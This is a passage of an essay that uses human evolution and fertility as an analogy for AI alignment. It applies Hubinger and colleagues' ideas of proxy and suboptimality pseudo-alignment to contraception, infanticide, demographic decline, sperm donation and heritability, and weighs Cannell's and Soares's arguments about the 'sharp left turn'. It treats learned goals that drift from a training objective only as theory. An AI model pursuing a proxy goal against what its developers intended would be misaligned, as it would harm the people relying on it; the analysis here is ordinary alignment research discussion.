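The author also concedes that, in a sense, all pseudo-alignment results from proxy alignment. An agent with the wrong goal can do well in training only if that goal is fairly close to the right one, and suboptimality alignment is then one way such an agent can go wrong later. This seems right about contraception, because sex did lead to both pleasure and children, but it isn't right about the robot that believes the dirt it cleans up ceases to exist. Hubinger and colleagues' causal graphs require a common cause of success at both objectives, and cleaning never reduced the amount of stuff in existence.

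### Changing one thing at a time

One can tell the two readings apart by giving the agent more knowledge or means in the same environment, and then changing the environment while keeping the agent's knowledge and means the same.

A hypothetical forager cares only about sweetness. His forest has ripe fruit, which gives him 5 units of sweetness and raises his fitness by 2 units. It also has a buried root, which gives him 8 units of sweetness but contains a mild poison that lowers his fitness by 1 unit. At first he doesn't know about the root. In a changed forest, a different species has replaced the fruit trees, and its fruit is just as sweet but has no nutritional value.

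| | Doesn't know about the root | Knows about the root |
|---|---|---|
| Old forest | Eats fruit: sweetness 5, fitness +2 | Eats root: sweetness 8, fitness −1 |
| Changed forest | Eats fruit: sweetness 5, fitness 0 | Eats root: sweetness 8, fitness −1 |

If he learns about the root in the old forest, his fitness falls by 3 and he gets more of what he wants, which is an example of suboptimality unmasking. If instead the forest changes and he learns nothing, proxy breakdown lowers his fitness by 2, while he eats as he always did and enjoys it just as much.

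When both things happen, his fitness falls by 3 in total, but there is no single correct way to divide the loss. If he learned about the root before the trees changed, his knowledge caused all of it. If the trees changed first, they caused a loss of 2, and his knowledge caused the remaining 1. The same problem arises with modern people, whose knowledge and surroundings have changed together.

The beetle is an easy case of proxy breakdown, so far as a beetle has a goal at all. In bush without bottles, a male who knew more about where to find females would probably leave more offspring. Where bottles are scattered around, ants may kill a male with the same knowledge while he courts one. A further test would be to give a male among the bottles the ability to tell them from females. If he then left the bottle, he had wanted a female and made a mistake. If he stayed, he had wanted something that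 the bottle also provides.

A new means of contraception can be enough on its own to lower births. Suppose a forager couple who want no baby this year acquire a reliable contraceptive, and nothing else about their lives changes. They will probably use it. A change in the environment alone could also lower births. If a contraceptive got into a city's water supply without anyone knowing, people would have as much sex as before, but the births would stop. Disease has had a similar effect. In parts of Central Africa in the mid-twentieth century, untreated sexually transmitted infections left many women unable to have children, although they had not chosen to have fewer.

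Many couples in the city with the contaminated water would be distressed, but couples who buy contraceptives get what they want. Contraception as people use it is therefore much more like finding the root than living among the changed trees.

This doesn't show that contraception would have reduced the foragers' fitness. If they had used it only to space out births, so that each child was more likely to survive, they might have left more descendants. A better way of getting what people want reduces their fitness only if, all things considered, they want fewer surviving children than they could have. Whether they want this may depend on the environment.

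### Who made the new environment?

People made nearly everything that is new in their surroundings, whereas the beetles did not make the bottles. Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky attributes the break with inclusive fitness to technology, including contraception, that arrived in "one very fast burst", together with more reflection and faster cultural change. This account combines greater capability with a changed environment. The two are hard to separate for humanity as a whole, because people changed their environment by becoming more capable.

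The distinction is easier to make for an individual. Someone born in 1990 did nothing to bring about supermarkets and doesn't know how to refine sugar, so cheap sweets are as much a part of their environment as the bottles are of the beetle's. The confectioner who designs the sweets has become better at getting the money he wants by changing what other people's tastes respond to, so his greater capability can cause their proxies to break down.

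The essay's fifth condition blurs this distinction because it counts anything that lets an agent do more as a new capability. By that standard, a bottle gives a male beetle a new capability, because he can mount it. Every case of proxy breakdown then counts as suboptimality alignment, and the label no longer identifies the cause.

Overeating depends mostly on a person's surroundings, while contraception depends mostly on what the person knows and carries. A city-dweller who joined a foraging camp in the ancestral environment would have no supermarket and would have to eat fruit, meat, tubers and occasionally honeycomb like everyone else. But the same person would still know about withdrawal and the fertile days of the cycle, and any pills they brought would work until they ran out.

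### Family limitation among foragers

If contraception is an old desire pursued more capably, we should find signs that people tried to limit their families when they had only worse methods. Sotala argues that they did, and that people have always been able to do so by killing or neglecting infants. He therefore rejects the view that desire for sex produced children until contraception separated the two.

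He quotes *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which gathers examples from South America. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, women commonly had several brief affairs before settling into a stable relationship, and often buried the babies born of these affairs. In fieldwork that Paul Bugos and Lorraine McCarthy published in 1984, 54 of 141 births (38 per cent) ended in infanticide. The Aché of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, and the Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed only three to a family.

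*Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* (Kimbrough, Myers and Robson, 2021) collects wider estimates. Some put infanticide among modern foragers at 15 to 50 per cent, and another puts infanticide and abortion together at 23 to 35 per cent. Before the Aché had peaceful contact with outsiders, 14 per cent of their boys and 23 per cent of their girls died by homicide before the age of ten. Pleistocene people probably also limited births by abstaining from sex and by breastfeeding for years, which delays the return of ovulation.

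Kimbrough and colleagues add that the human population grew by only about 0.001 to 0.003 per cent a year during the Pleistocene. Even the higher rate is less than a tenth of a per cent per generation, so the average woman had barely more than two children who went on to reproduce. If she gave birth to five, nearly three on average never reproduced. The growth rate doesn't show how many of those died of disease or hunger and how many were killed by people, so by itself it is weak evidence for deliberate control.

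Infanticide doesn't always show that parents wanted a smaller family, either, because others may sometimes have made the choice. Kimbrough and colleagues stress that other members of a band took part in these decisions. They also propose that elders had the children of violent men killed, though they admit that their evidence for this is largely circumstantial.

Infanticide can increase the number of children who survive, which is a more serious problem for the view that it was an early form of misalignment. Suppose that a forager with a one-year-old has another baby, and that each child would have a 35 per cent chance of reaching adulthood if she tried to raise both. On average, 0.7 of her children would survive. If abandoning the baby raises the older child's chance to 75 per cent, the average rises to 0.75. If it raises that chance only to 60 per cent, abandoning the baby lowers her fitness.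 Mothers who responded to these odds would have been following a desire that served their fitness rather well, however terrible the act. Contraception would have spared them the pregnancy and left them more strength to care for the older child.

According to *The Anthropology of Childhood*, foragers have smaller families because young children are a burden when the group moves, while farmers have larger ones because children soon begin to work. Sotala infers that selection gave people a way of weighing children against other things, and that this weighing still works as it always has. He cites Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is making people's attitudes more like those of foragers again. On this view, contraception lets people from farming cultures get around their taboos against infanticide.

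A commenter replies that nobody thinks people have acquired new drives, and that the claim is that the same drives now have different consequences for fitness. Sotala accepts this but says he objects only to the stronger claim that human behaviour has become completely disconnected from what selection favoured.

To extend the commenter's reply, suppose that people do inherit a disposition to have fewer children when each one looks like a heavy burden. Among foragers, a heavy burden was a sign that another baby might lead to an older child's death. Among well-off people today, the burden may be university fees or a smaller bedroom, and the older child will almost certainly survive either way. If the disposition still responds to the burden, it is responding to a cue that no longer indicates a threat to the older child's life. The proxy would then have broken down, but in the desire to provide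 well for one's children rather than in the desire for sex.

*Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* similarly describes modern parents as having fewer children and investing more in each when children need long and costly preparation. It also reports that contraception, abortion and institutions that take in unwanted children have dramatically reduced infanticide. *Child murder in the Early Bronze Age* calls infanticide a global phenomenon where resources are limited and effective birth control is absent. If contraception replaces infanticide when it becomes available, at least some people were already trying to limit how many children they raised.

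### Europe before the pill

European couples began having fewer children long before modern contraceptives existed. *The Decline of Fertility in Europe* (1986), edited by Ansley Coale and Susan Cotts Watkins, reports on a Princeton project that measured this decline province by province. The researchers divided the number of births to married women by the number those women would have had at the rates of the Hutterites, a religious community in North America with very large families. They treated a lasting 10 per cent fall in this ratio as the sign that couples had begun to limit their families.

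The decline was under way in France by the early nineteenth century and began in most other European provinces between about 1870 and 1920. Couples relied mainly on withdrawal, abstinence and abortion. Rubber condoms and pessaries, though on sale, can't explain a change that began so early in France. Even before the decline, people in north-western Europe had kept births down by marrying late, and a tenth or more of women never married.

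The timing makes it hard to argue that a new invention started the decline, but a new idea may have. Coale had proposed in 1973 that fertility within marriage falls when couples see family size as a choice, see an advantage in having fewer children, and know an effective method. The decline often spread within a language area and paused at its border, as it did between French and Flemish speakers in Belgium. Neighbours who share a language might teach each other a technique, which would add to what they know, or persuade each other that large families are foolish, which would change what they want. John Brown and Timothy Guinnane argued in 2007 that provinces are too large and varied for the project's methods to rule out economic causes, so even the importance of shared ideas is uncertain.

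At the birth rates of 1933, a woman in England and Wales would have had about 1.7 children, too few to replace the population. By 1964, three years after the pill became available to married women, the figure was about 2.9. Couples in the 1960s had better contraceptives than their parents, yet for a time they had more children. What they wanted and could afford must have mattered more than the available methods.

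### Wanted children and available contraceptives

Economists have argued over the same question with evidence from poorer countries. In *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies*, Pritchett (1994) found that differences in how many children women say they want account for 90 per cent of the differences in birth rates between countries. He concluded that reducing the demand for children, for instance by educating girls, lowers births far more than supplying contraceptives does.

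Women's answers about how many children they want might be misleading. A mother of six may say she always wanted six, and a woman who can't get contraceptives may not think about wanting fewer. *Desired fertility and the impact of population policies* addresses this by using questions about both past and future births, along with a statistical technique that relies only on the part of women's stated desires that other factors predict. The result was much the same with these methods.

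Pritchett's figure of 90 per cent is good evidence that birth rates don't differ between countries mainly because some lack contraceptives, but it cannot show that contraception is unimportant. If women in three countries wanted six, four and two children respectively, women in all three would have six without contraception. With perfect contraception everywhere, they would have six, four and two, and desires would account for all of the differences, even though contraception made the smaller families possible. We should expect births to match desires closely where people already have adequate methods.

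Knowles, Akin and Guilkey (1994), in *The Impact of Population Policies*, agreed with Pritchett that social and economic change is a very important cause of falling births, but did not agree that family planning programmes have only a small effect. De Silva and Tenreyro point out that the global campaign to reduce population growth provided contraceptives and also tried to persuade people that small families were better. Where a programme did both, we can't tell from a later fall in births which part worked.

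A programme in the Matlab area of Bangladesh made contraceptives easier to get while leaving other conditions largely unchanged. From 1977, workers visited women at home and offered them contraceptives, while nearby villages had only the usual government services. Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz (2007) compared 141 villages and found that by 1982 fertility was about 15 per cent lower in the visited villages, a difference that lasted until 1996. Persuasion, or the maternal and child health care that accompanied the visits, may explain some of this. But better access did reduce births among people living in much the same conditions. The reduction was appreciable, though far smaller than the full fall from large families to small ones.

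A lack of means may still have been the main limit sometimes, because the older methods made people give up something else they wanted. Abstinence meant giving up sex, withdrawal depended on the man's self-control, and infanticide came after nine months of pregnancy and a dangerous birth. People could have small families or frequent sex without worry, but it was very hard to have both. Desires and circumstances seem to have affected how many children people had more than the available methods did, but the lack of a good method was the main obstacle to having sex without children.

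### Sexual partners and children in Britain

If contraception separated sex from births, a taste for many sexual partners should have stopped leading to more children once contraception became widely available. The biologists Siliang Song and Jianzhi Zhang tested a similar prediction with data on more than 300,000 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large database of genetic and health information. They were investigating why genetic variants associated with same-sex behaviour persist although the behaviour itself produces no children, according to the University of Michigan's *Contraception, evolution and the genetic maintenance of same-sex sexual behavior* (2023). Brendan Zietsch and colleagues had proposed in 2021 that heterosexual carriers of these variants have more partners and so might have more children.

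Song and Zhang found that among heterosexuals the correlation between number of partners and number of children had changed from positive to negative since the 1960s. They also found that the genetic variants linked to same-sex behaviour were associated with having more children among people who first had sex between 1950 and 1959, but fewer among those who first had sex in the 1960s. The pill became available to married women in Britain in 1961 and to unmarried women in 1967.

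This link between two traits through shared genetic variants is a genetic correlation. *Life without sex*, another UK Biobank study, explains that genetic correlations matter more for evolution than correlations between the traits themselves, because selection changes a population only through what people inherit. The finding is therefore more direct evidence about selection than a survey of sexual habits would be.

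Contraception may not explain the whole reversal. The University of Michigan's *Genetic variants underlying male bisexual behavior, risk-taking linked to more children* describes contraception as having "decoupled" the number of children from the number of partners. But if contraception only decoupled them, the correlation should have fallen to about zero. Instead it became negative, meaning that people with more partners tended to have fewer children, perhaps because they married later or spent less of their lives in a stable relationship. Britain also legalized abortion in 1967 and made divorce easier soon afterwards, so the timing alone doesn't show that the pill was the cause.

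A dispute over the researchers' next study gives more reason for caution. Song and Zhang (2024) reported that genetic variants associated with bisexual behaviour in men are also associated with having more children, which they attributed to variants that also promote risk-taking. Benning, Carlson and colleagues (2025) reanalysed that work in *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics* and found that the data could not distinguish this explanation from others. They did not reanalyse the 2023 study, but they warn that genetic studies of behaviour can pick up effects of social background that happen to vary with ancestry, and no known method removes these effects completely.

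The number of partners is also a poor measure of how much people want sex, since a couple who have been faithful for thirty years may have had sex thousands of times. The 2023 study compares people within one country who differ in a trait, before and after a new contraceptive method arrived. Its results suggest that the trait went from helping reproduction to hindering it within about a decade.

### Both labels can apply

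People can be both proxy aligned and suboptimality aligned. The desire for sex was a proxy for fitness because sex caused births. People who wanted sex but not all the births were also suboptimality aligned, because they lacked a good way to have sex without births. Both kinds of alignment can also fail in the same people. A couple may have only one child because they think a second would be too expensive, which could be proxy breakdown, and carry out that decision with the pill, which gives them a capability their ancestors lacked.

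| What people want | What they now do | Best reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sex without another pregnancy | Use contraception | Suboptimality unmasking |
| Sexual pleasure | Watch pornography | Proxy breakdown for the viewer, if it lowers fitness at all |
| Sweet and fatty food | Overeat | Proxy breakdown for the eater |
| A sweet taste without weight gain | Choose sucralose knowingly | Suboptimality unmasking, with little known effect on fitness |
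| To provide well for each child | Have one or two children | Probably proxy breakdown, with contraception as the means |
| Status | Postpone children for a career | Both, if careers bring status but no longer bring more children |

The rows on pornography and food differ from *(Non-deceptive) Suboptimality Alignment*, which counts both as unmasking. That would be fair if humanity were a single agent that had learned to make these things, but most people who watch pornography or eat these foods have learned nothing that would let them make either in a foraging camp.

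The two readings also differ on what would reverse the change. If sweets and snacks disappeared from the shops, most people would eat less sugar whether they wanted to or not. If contraceptives disappeared, births would probably rise, but couples who wanted two children would still know about withdrawal and the fertile days. French couples in the early nineteenth century limited their families with less knowledge than that.

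## How far has human reproduction come apart from fitness?

French couples who limited their families in the early nineteenth century were unusual, but most people now live in countries where women have too few children to replace the population. Demographers usually measure fertility with the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have if, at each age, she gave birth at this year's rate for women of that age. The world's rate was 5.3 in 1963, according to Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025). The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts it at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990.

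A population needs a fertility rate of about 2.1 children per woman to keep its size without migration. In 2024, 131 of 237 countries and areas were below this level, and 68 per cent of the world's people lived in them, according to N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*.

The world as a whole may have fallen below replacement too. In a 2026 paper covered by Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick adjusted the UN's 2026 fertility figure of 2.23 to allow for recent birth registrations. They got 2.19 at most, and they estimate that replacement currently takes about 2.20. They acknowledge that measurement error could explain the small difference. The population will keep growing for some time either way, because the large generations born a few decades ago are now having children. Fernández-Villaverde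 and Norrick expect it to peak at around nine billion in about 2056, whereas the UN expects a peak of 10.29 billion in 2084.

Fertility rates vary widely between countries. Two dozen countries in sub-Saharan Africa have rates of 4 or more children per woman, and Voronoi's *Total Fertility Rates By Country* ranks Chad highest. The United States recorded 3,606,400 births in 2025, 1 per cent fewer than the year before, according to provisional data in CDC's *U.S. Births down 1% in 2025* (2026). Singapore is rich and pays people to have children, but its fertility rate fell to a record low in 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. South Korea's rate rose slightly, according to annual statistics ministry figures reported in The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026).

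| Country | Births per woman | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chad | 6.03 | 2024 | Voronoi |
| United States | 1.57 | 2025 | To Vima |
| Mexico | 1.51 | 2025 | Qazinform |
| Iran | 1.35 | 2025 | Qazinform |
| Colombia | 1.01 | 2025 | Qazinform |
| Thailand | 0.87 | 2025 | Qazinform |
| Singapore | 0.87 | 2025 | bne IntelliNews |
| South Korea | 0.80 | 2025 | The Korea Times |

South Korea's fertility rate fell to a low of 0.72 in 2023, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea’s birthrate, the world’s lowest, rises again*. It had risen to 0.9 by the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026).

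The figure is low partly because women are postponing births, which reduces the number of births in any one year even if each woman ends up with as many children as before. The demographers John Bongaarts and Griffith Feeney proposed a correction that divides the rate by 1 minus the yearly rise in mothers' average age. South Korean mothers' average age rose by 0.2 years in 2025, which gives a corrected rate of roughly 0.80 ÷ 0.8 = 1.0. (The full method does this separately for first, second and later births.) Even at 1.0, a hundred women would have only about 49 daughters and 24 granddaughters.

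In a 2024 government survey, South Koreans considered 1.89 children ideal on average. Many evidently have fewer children than they would like, though even that average would be too low to replace the population.

### Vining's puzzle

National averages don't show whether the people who could most easily raise more children do so. In 1986 the demographer Daniel Vining argued that these people don't, and called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the study of human social behaviour as a product of evolution. If people use good circumstances to increase their genetic representation, the rich should have larger families than the poor. But in the evidence Vining reviewed from modern urban societies, people with more wealth, more success and higher measured ability tended to have fewer children. The exceptions were people who had their children between about 1935 and 1960,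 when birth rates were rising. Sociobiologists had mostly relied on those generations for evidence that success still led to more children.

The inverse relationship is less general than Vining thought, at least for men. Daniel Nettle and Thomas Pollet reported in 2008 that among British men born in 1958, those with higher incomes had more children, mainly because poor men more often remained childless. Martin Kolk later found that among Swedes born between 1940 and 1970, men with higher lifetime incomes had more children, whenever in that period they were born. Among women, the relationship changed from negative for those born earlier to positive for those born later.

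These findings only partly resolve the puzzle. A rich Swede may have slightly more children than a poor one, but he could support ten and usually has two or three. The difference between income groups, a fraction of a child, is easier to explain than why people with ample means stop so early.

### Three tests of the puzzle

Daniel Pérusse (1993) suspected that status still helped men get sex, but that this no longer led to more children. He asked a representative sample of men in Quebec about their income, education, occupation, children and recent sex lives. From the number of partners each man had and how often he had sex with them, Pérusse estimated how many conceptions would have resulted without contraception. Status accounted for as much as 62 per cent of the variation in these potential conceptions, but it did not predict the number of actual children.

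That figure is the highest of his estimates, and it depends on men reporting their sex lives honestly, which high-status men may have reasons not to do. If the pattern is real, the desire for status still leads to sex, much as it did in the nonindustrial societies that von Rueden and Jaeggi studied, where status was associated with having more surviving children. Pérusse attributed the lack of extra children among the high-status men in his study to contraception and monogamy.

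People might instead have fewer children to have more grandchildren. A couple with two children can spend more on each, and if those children do well enough, they may have larger families themselves. This works only if children from small families have many more children than those from larger families. If a couple has two children who each have two, they get four grandchildren. A couple with three children gets as many if their children average only 1.33 each.

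Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and colleagues (1995) looked for this trade-off among 7,107 men living in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Men from larger families did get less education and earn less, but they still had enough children that larger families produced more grandchildren, up to the largest families in the sample. By this measure, most men had far fewer children than would have maximized their fitness.

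Counting only as far as grandchildren might be too soon, since the advantages of wealth could build up over several generations. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson (2012) therefore followed the descendants of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929. Small families and high social position both predicted better education and higher incomes across four generations, but neither predicted more descendants. The benefit of a small family was greatest in families that were already well off. The number of children a person had was a good guide to their long-run number of descendants.

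The Swedish families who had few children gained descendants with a higher social position. We would expect this if people care about their children's standing and no longer need to worry much about their survival, but not if people were aiming, consciously or otherwise, at long-term fitness.

Twentieth-century Sweden was unusually safe, so evidence from there could miss a benefit of high status that appears only in disasters. James Boone and Karen Kessler suggested in 1999 that high status might increase fitness in the long run because rich families survive rare famines and epidemics in which poor ones die out. But the crises would have to be severe. If two groups start at the same size, and couples have three surviving children in one and two in the other, the first group will be 7.6 times as large as the second after five generations. A disaster that spared the second group entirely would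 have to kill 87 per cent of the first to make them equal again. Boone and Kessler's idea is more plausible for the past, when disasters were more common and differences in fertility may have been smaller.

### The dispute of 1990

Some researchers tried to solve Vining's puzzle, while others thought that counting children was the wrong way to study human nature. Tooby and Cosmides quote the biologist Austin Hughes as a supporter of the view they opposed. Hughes thought that explaining present behaviour by its past advantages was a weak method, and that any biological explanation of present behaviour must appeal to its current effect on inclusive fitness.

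Tooby and Cosmides reply that this gets the order of causes wrong. Past selection shaped living people, and the selection acting on them now can only affect later generations. If people's behaviour still serves their fitness, it is because the present happens to resemble the past in the ways that matter to their inherited mechanisms. They also complain that someone determined to find a present benefit will always find one. To explain why kibbutz children did not marry each other, such a researcher might propose that strangers make better partners because they are easier to deceive than childhood companions.

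Symons uses three examples to argue that the number of offspring is a poor guide to what a trait is for. Fever may be an adaptation against infection, but the animals with the highest fevers may have the fewest young, because they were the most seriously ill. The lens of the eye focuses light, and nobody would learn more about it by counting the children of people with good and bad eyesight. People who step out of the way of trucks probably have more children than people who don't, but that difference doesn't explain how they see the truck.

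Symons's most difficult case is a real finding. In 1988 the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon reported that among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, men who had killed had more children than other men of their age. Symons accepts the correlation but asks what we can infer from it about the mind. It is consistent with men having an adaptation for killing, a tendency to copy successful men, or a desire for whatever their culture honours. He thinks Chagnon would not have given up any belief about human psychology if killers had turned out to have no more children than anyone else.

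Paul Turke, on the other side, had argued that such studies could show how far conscious thought works as a general fitness maximizer, by comparing the results of what people do with those of the alternatives they had. Symons compares a mind whose only rule is to maximize offspring to a chess program whose only rule is "win", with no instructions for how to do it.

This seems right about design, but birth rates can still be evidence against the claim that people want above all to leave as many descendants as possible. Symons himself uses them this way. He points out that people in industrial societies have far fewer children than they could, and that they know it, because everyone has seen couples of ordinary means with very large families. Yet few people copy these couples. If people wanted descendants above all, this knowledge should lead them to have more children. His argument doesn't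 depend on assumptions about the Pleistocene or on a theory of mental mechanisms.

We can't reliably infer people's desires from how many children they have. A couple in a society without good contraception may have eight children because they want descendants, because they want sex, or because they need help on the farm. A low birth rate doesn't show that people hardly care about having children, since South Koreans have fewer children on average than they consider ideal. Low birth rates are good evidence against a desire for fitness that overrides everything else, but poor evidence of how strong people's other desires are.

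### Counting heads

However, Symons also reports Tooby's remark that people cannot have behaved too maladaptively since the invention of farming, because there are many more of them now than there were before it.

Jacob Cannell bases an argument about AI on this observation in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He gives a typical great ape species a score of 1 and humans a score above 10,000, which is about right. The world's population is about 8.3 billion, according to Statistics Times' *Demographics of World*. That is about 41,500 times the size of a great ape species with 200,000 members, which would be doing well by the standards of living gorillas and chimpanzees.

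Cannell says a true failure of alignment would be a species that became intelligent enough to develop technology, then lost interest in reproducing and died out. He notes that no one has found the ruins of such a species, but acknowledges a selection effect, since a species that had failed in this way would not be around to discuss it. The absence of ruins is also weak evidence because, as far as anyone knows, humans are the only species on Earth to have developed advanced technology, and they have had effective contraception for only a few generations.

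*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, posted in January 2026, reaches a similar conclusion more tentatively. It calls humans "(somewhat) 'aligned'" and suggests that the drives people describe as misaligned led to industrial civilization and its huge population. It argues that if people in the distant past had been given a stronger drive to reproduce, there might be fewer people now, because their ancestors would have spent less time on everything else. A commenter asks how anyone could define this claim, let alone measure it, and the author concedes that it is the most speculative argument in the post.

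Births per woman have fallen by more than half since 1963, yet the world population has more than doubled, because far more children survive and adults live longer. People built sewers and developed vaccines because they wanted to avoid illness and keep their children alive, not because they were trying to spread their genes. Those desires were still very good proxies for fitness in an environment unlike any in which they evolved. They probably increased the population more than a general wish for descendants could have without the knowledge to act on it.

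A future population decline might change this conclusion, but it would have to be very large. If the population peaked at nine billion and then fell to 100 million, humans would still outnumber the hypothetical great ape species by 500 to one.

### What the critics compare

Cannell's critics don't deny these numbers. One replies that people obviously don't maximize the relative frequency of their genes, given their opportunities, and often know they don't. Cannell compares humans with other species, while the critic compares what people do with the best they could do.

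Both comparisons can apply to the same couple. Suppose couples in some country average three surviving children, and one couple has two but could have raised six.

| What one counts | Result for the example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The whole population | Grows by 3 ÷ 2, or 50 per cent a generation | Success |
| The couple's share of the gene pool | Falls to 2 ÷ 3 of what it was | Mild failure |
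| The couple's share compared with what they could have had | 2 ÷ 6, or a third | Large failure |

The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. In South Korea, where the average is 0.80 children, a couple with two children have 2.5 times the average. Their genes become much more common in the population, even as the population shrinks. Relative frequency better describes what selection favours, as the example of gene A showed, but it can't be used to judge humanity as a whole.

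Inclusive fitness also counts the relatives people help, so a person without children could in principle still have high fitness. To make up for two children of her own, a woman would have to enable her full siblings to raise four extra children. Some aunts may have managed this where young children often died, but it can't be common in a country where hardly anyone has four children.

The fairest summary of the evidence comes from a commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, who says that people do much better at having babies than chance and much worse than the optimum. Whether to call this aligned is, as the commenter adds, a matter of interpretation, but the right baseline depends on what one wants to learn. Comparing humans with gorillas shows how well humans have reproduced so far, while learning what people are trying to do requires looking at the options they turn down.

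### Offers people refuse

Nate Soares uses imaginary offers to examine people's motives. One offer would replace a person's enjoyment of scenery with a mechanism that serves fitness better. Someone might object that a person who didn't enjoy art would be less attractive to partners, so Soares adds just enough extra attractiveness to the offer to make up for the loss. He still expects people to refuse, and to notice that they aren't deciding based on how many offspring they would have.

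In his most extreme offer, someone kills you and uses your atoms to build an entity that does nothing but promote your genes, as effectively as those atoms can. A person who cared only about inclusive fitness should consider this one of the best offers anyone could make, but most people would find it horrifying.

These refusals show that people are not pure fitness maximizers, but few biologists ever thought they were. They are weak evidence of how much people value descendants compared with other things. A devoted mother who badly wanted a fourth child would also refuse to be killed and replaced, because she would want to raise the child herself. Selection would also have favored a fear of death, whatever else people wanted, because in the past nobody who accepted such an offer would have got the promised descendants.

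Everyday choices are more informative because having more children would require less sacrifice. A couple with two children and a comfortable income could usually have a third if they accepted having less money, sleep and free time. By stopping at two, they forgo a 50% increase in their number of children. They may love the two they have more than anything in the world. Soares grants this too, and says that caring about children is compatible with not caring about fitness. Their choice shows that their wish for more descendants is weaker than their wish for a few ordinary comforts, or for giving more to the children they already have.

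Cannell replies that some people do consciously try to spread their bloodline, as the old nobility did, and that their genes would become more common if other motives failed too often. This claim about later generations depends on how far differences in these motives are inherited. In making it, he concedes that most people now living don't have the motive to any great degree.

### Sperm donation

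Sperm donation comes close to Soares's imaginary options at a small fraction of the price. A donor can have many children whom other people will carry, feed and educate. Britain allows up to ten families to use one man's donations. If this leads to ten children and he has two of his own, he has six times as many as he would have had without donating. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a man who had fathered more than 500 children to stop donating.

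Sperm banks advertise for donors and pay them or cover their expenses, yet only a tiny fraction of eligible men apply. If men wanted above all to spread their genes, they would compete to donate, and the banks could charge them for it.

Sperm donation is a less clear test than it seems, because most applicants never become donors. Allan Pacey and colleagues reported in 2023 on 11,712 men who applied to a sperm bank in Denmark and the United States. Fewer than 4 per cent became donors. If acceptance leads to ten children, an application yields about 0.4 children on average. But more than half of the applicants withdrew or stopped responding. Among those who carried on, roughly one in twelve succeeded, so a determined application yields about 0.8 children. That is still a high return for some medical tests and regular visits to a clinic, given that raising a child takes about two decades.

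Sperm donation is also an opportunity only because so few men want to donate, since a limited number of women use donated sperm. If five million men competed to father 100,000 children over twenty years, they would average 0.02 children each. Sperm donation can't show that men in general could have many more children, but it shows that almost any healthy man could improve his chances of having more as long as few others donate.

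Men might have reasons to refuse to donate sperm even if they cared a good deal about having descendants. Some don't know how donation works, some fear that the children will one day make demands on them, and some dislike the thought of having children they will never meet. This dislike could have served fitness, because where fathers provided food and protection, a child whose father took no interest in it was more likely to die. A donor's children have parents who wanted them enough to go to a clinic, and they are about as likely to survive as other children. If the reluctance did evolve this way, it now discourages men from donating even though the donor's absence doesn't put the child in danger.

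Sperm donation does little to satisfy the desires that usually lead people to have children, since it offers no partner, no baby to hold and not much admiration. Donors sometimes mention wanting genetic offspring, but a 2013 review by Uschi Van den Broeck and colleagues found that they also commonly donate for the money or to help people who can't have children.

A taste for donating sperm looks like an exception to Soares's concession that no small change to human psychology was likely to raise fitness dramatically. A man who enjoyed donating sperm as much as other men enjoy watching football could have several times as many children as they do, even with no interest in genetics. Selection had no chance to produce this taste in the ancestral environment because nobody could donate sperm then.

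## Is selection pulling human desires back toward fitness?

Natural selection continues despite contraception, and it may be slowly closing the gap between what people want and what serves their fitness. People still differ in how many children they have. If they inherit some of what makes them differ, the next generation will resemble the parents of large families more than the parents of small ones. For example, a desire to donate sperm could spread now that sperm banks exist, if sons inherited it.

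### What contraception exposed

Two forager women might enjoy sex equally, although only one of them longs for babies. Without reliable contraception, each might give birth five times, so the longing would make little difference to fitness. If both had the pill, the one who longs for babies might have three children and the other only one, so selection could favor the longing much more strongly.

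A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* expects selection to bring human desires back in line with fitness, perhaps by making people love having children more than they enjoy sex. Another commenter replies that if evolution could easily have done this, it would have done so long ago. But while sex reliably led to births, a stronger desire for children would have given little advantage.

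Collins and Page (2018) make the same point about variation in general in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. Selection tends to use up inherited variation in traits closely tied to reproduction, because the less fertile variants disappear, but a new environment can make other variants affect fertility. This fits studies of Danish twins, in which genes explained almost none of the variation in family size among women who had their children before birth rates began to fall, but as much as 40 to 50 per cent during the fall.

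Selection could now favour other traits besides wanting children. Lawrence Finer and Mia Zolna estimated that 45 per cent of pregnancies in the United States in 2011 were unintended, so a tendency to forget the pill could also spread. This would raise the number of births without bringing people's desires closer to fitness.

### How heritable is family size?

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that genetic differences account for. Twin studies estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genetic variants, with fraternal twins, who share about half of those that vary. The simplest estimate is twice the difference between the two groups' correlations. If family sizes correlated at 0.30 between identical twins and 0.15 between fraternal twins, the estimated heritability would be 0.30.

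Estimates of the heritability of fertility in modern populations mostly fall between 0.2 and 0.4, according to Collins and Page. One American study found a median of 0.33 for the number of children people had, and between 0.24 and 0.76 for the number they desired, considered ideal or expected. The wish for children therefore seems to be partly heritable too. Growing up in the same home generally explained less of the variation than genes did.

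Twin studies can overstate heritability if people treat identical twins more alike. Genome-wide studies avoid this problem by testing whether unrelated people with slightly more similar DNA have more similar numbers of children. Felix Tropf and colleagues used this method on British and Dutch women in 2015 and found that common variants accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in number of children. The method misses rare variants, so the true figure probably lies between theirs and the twin estimates.

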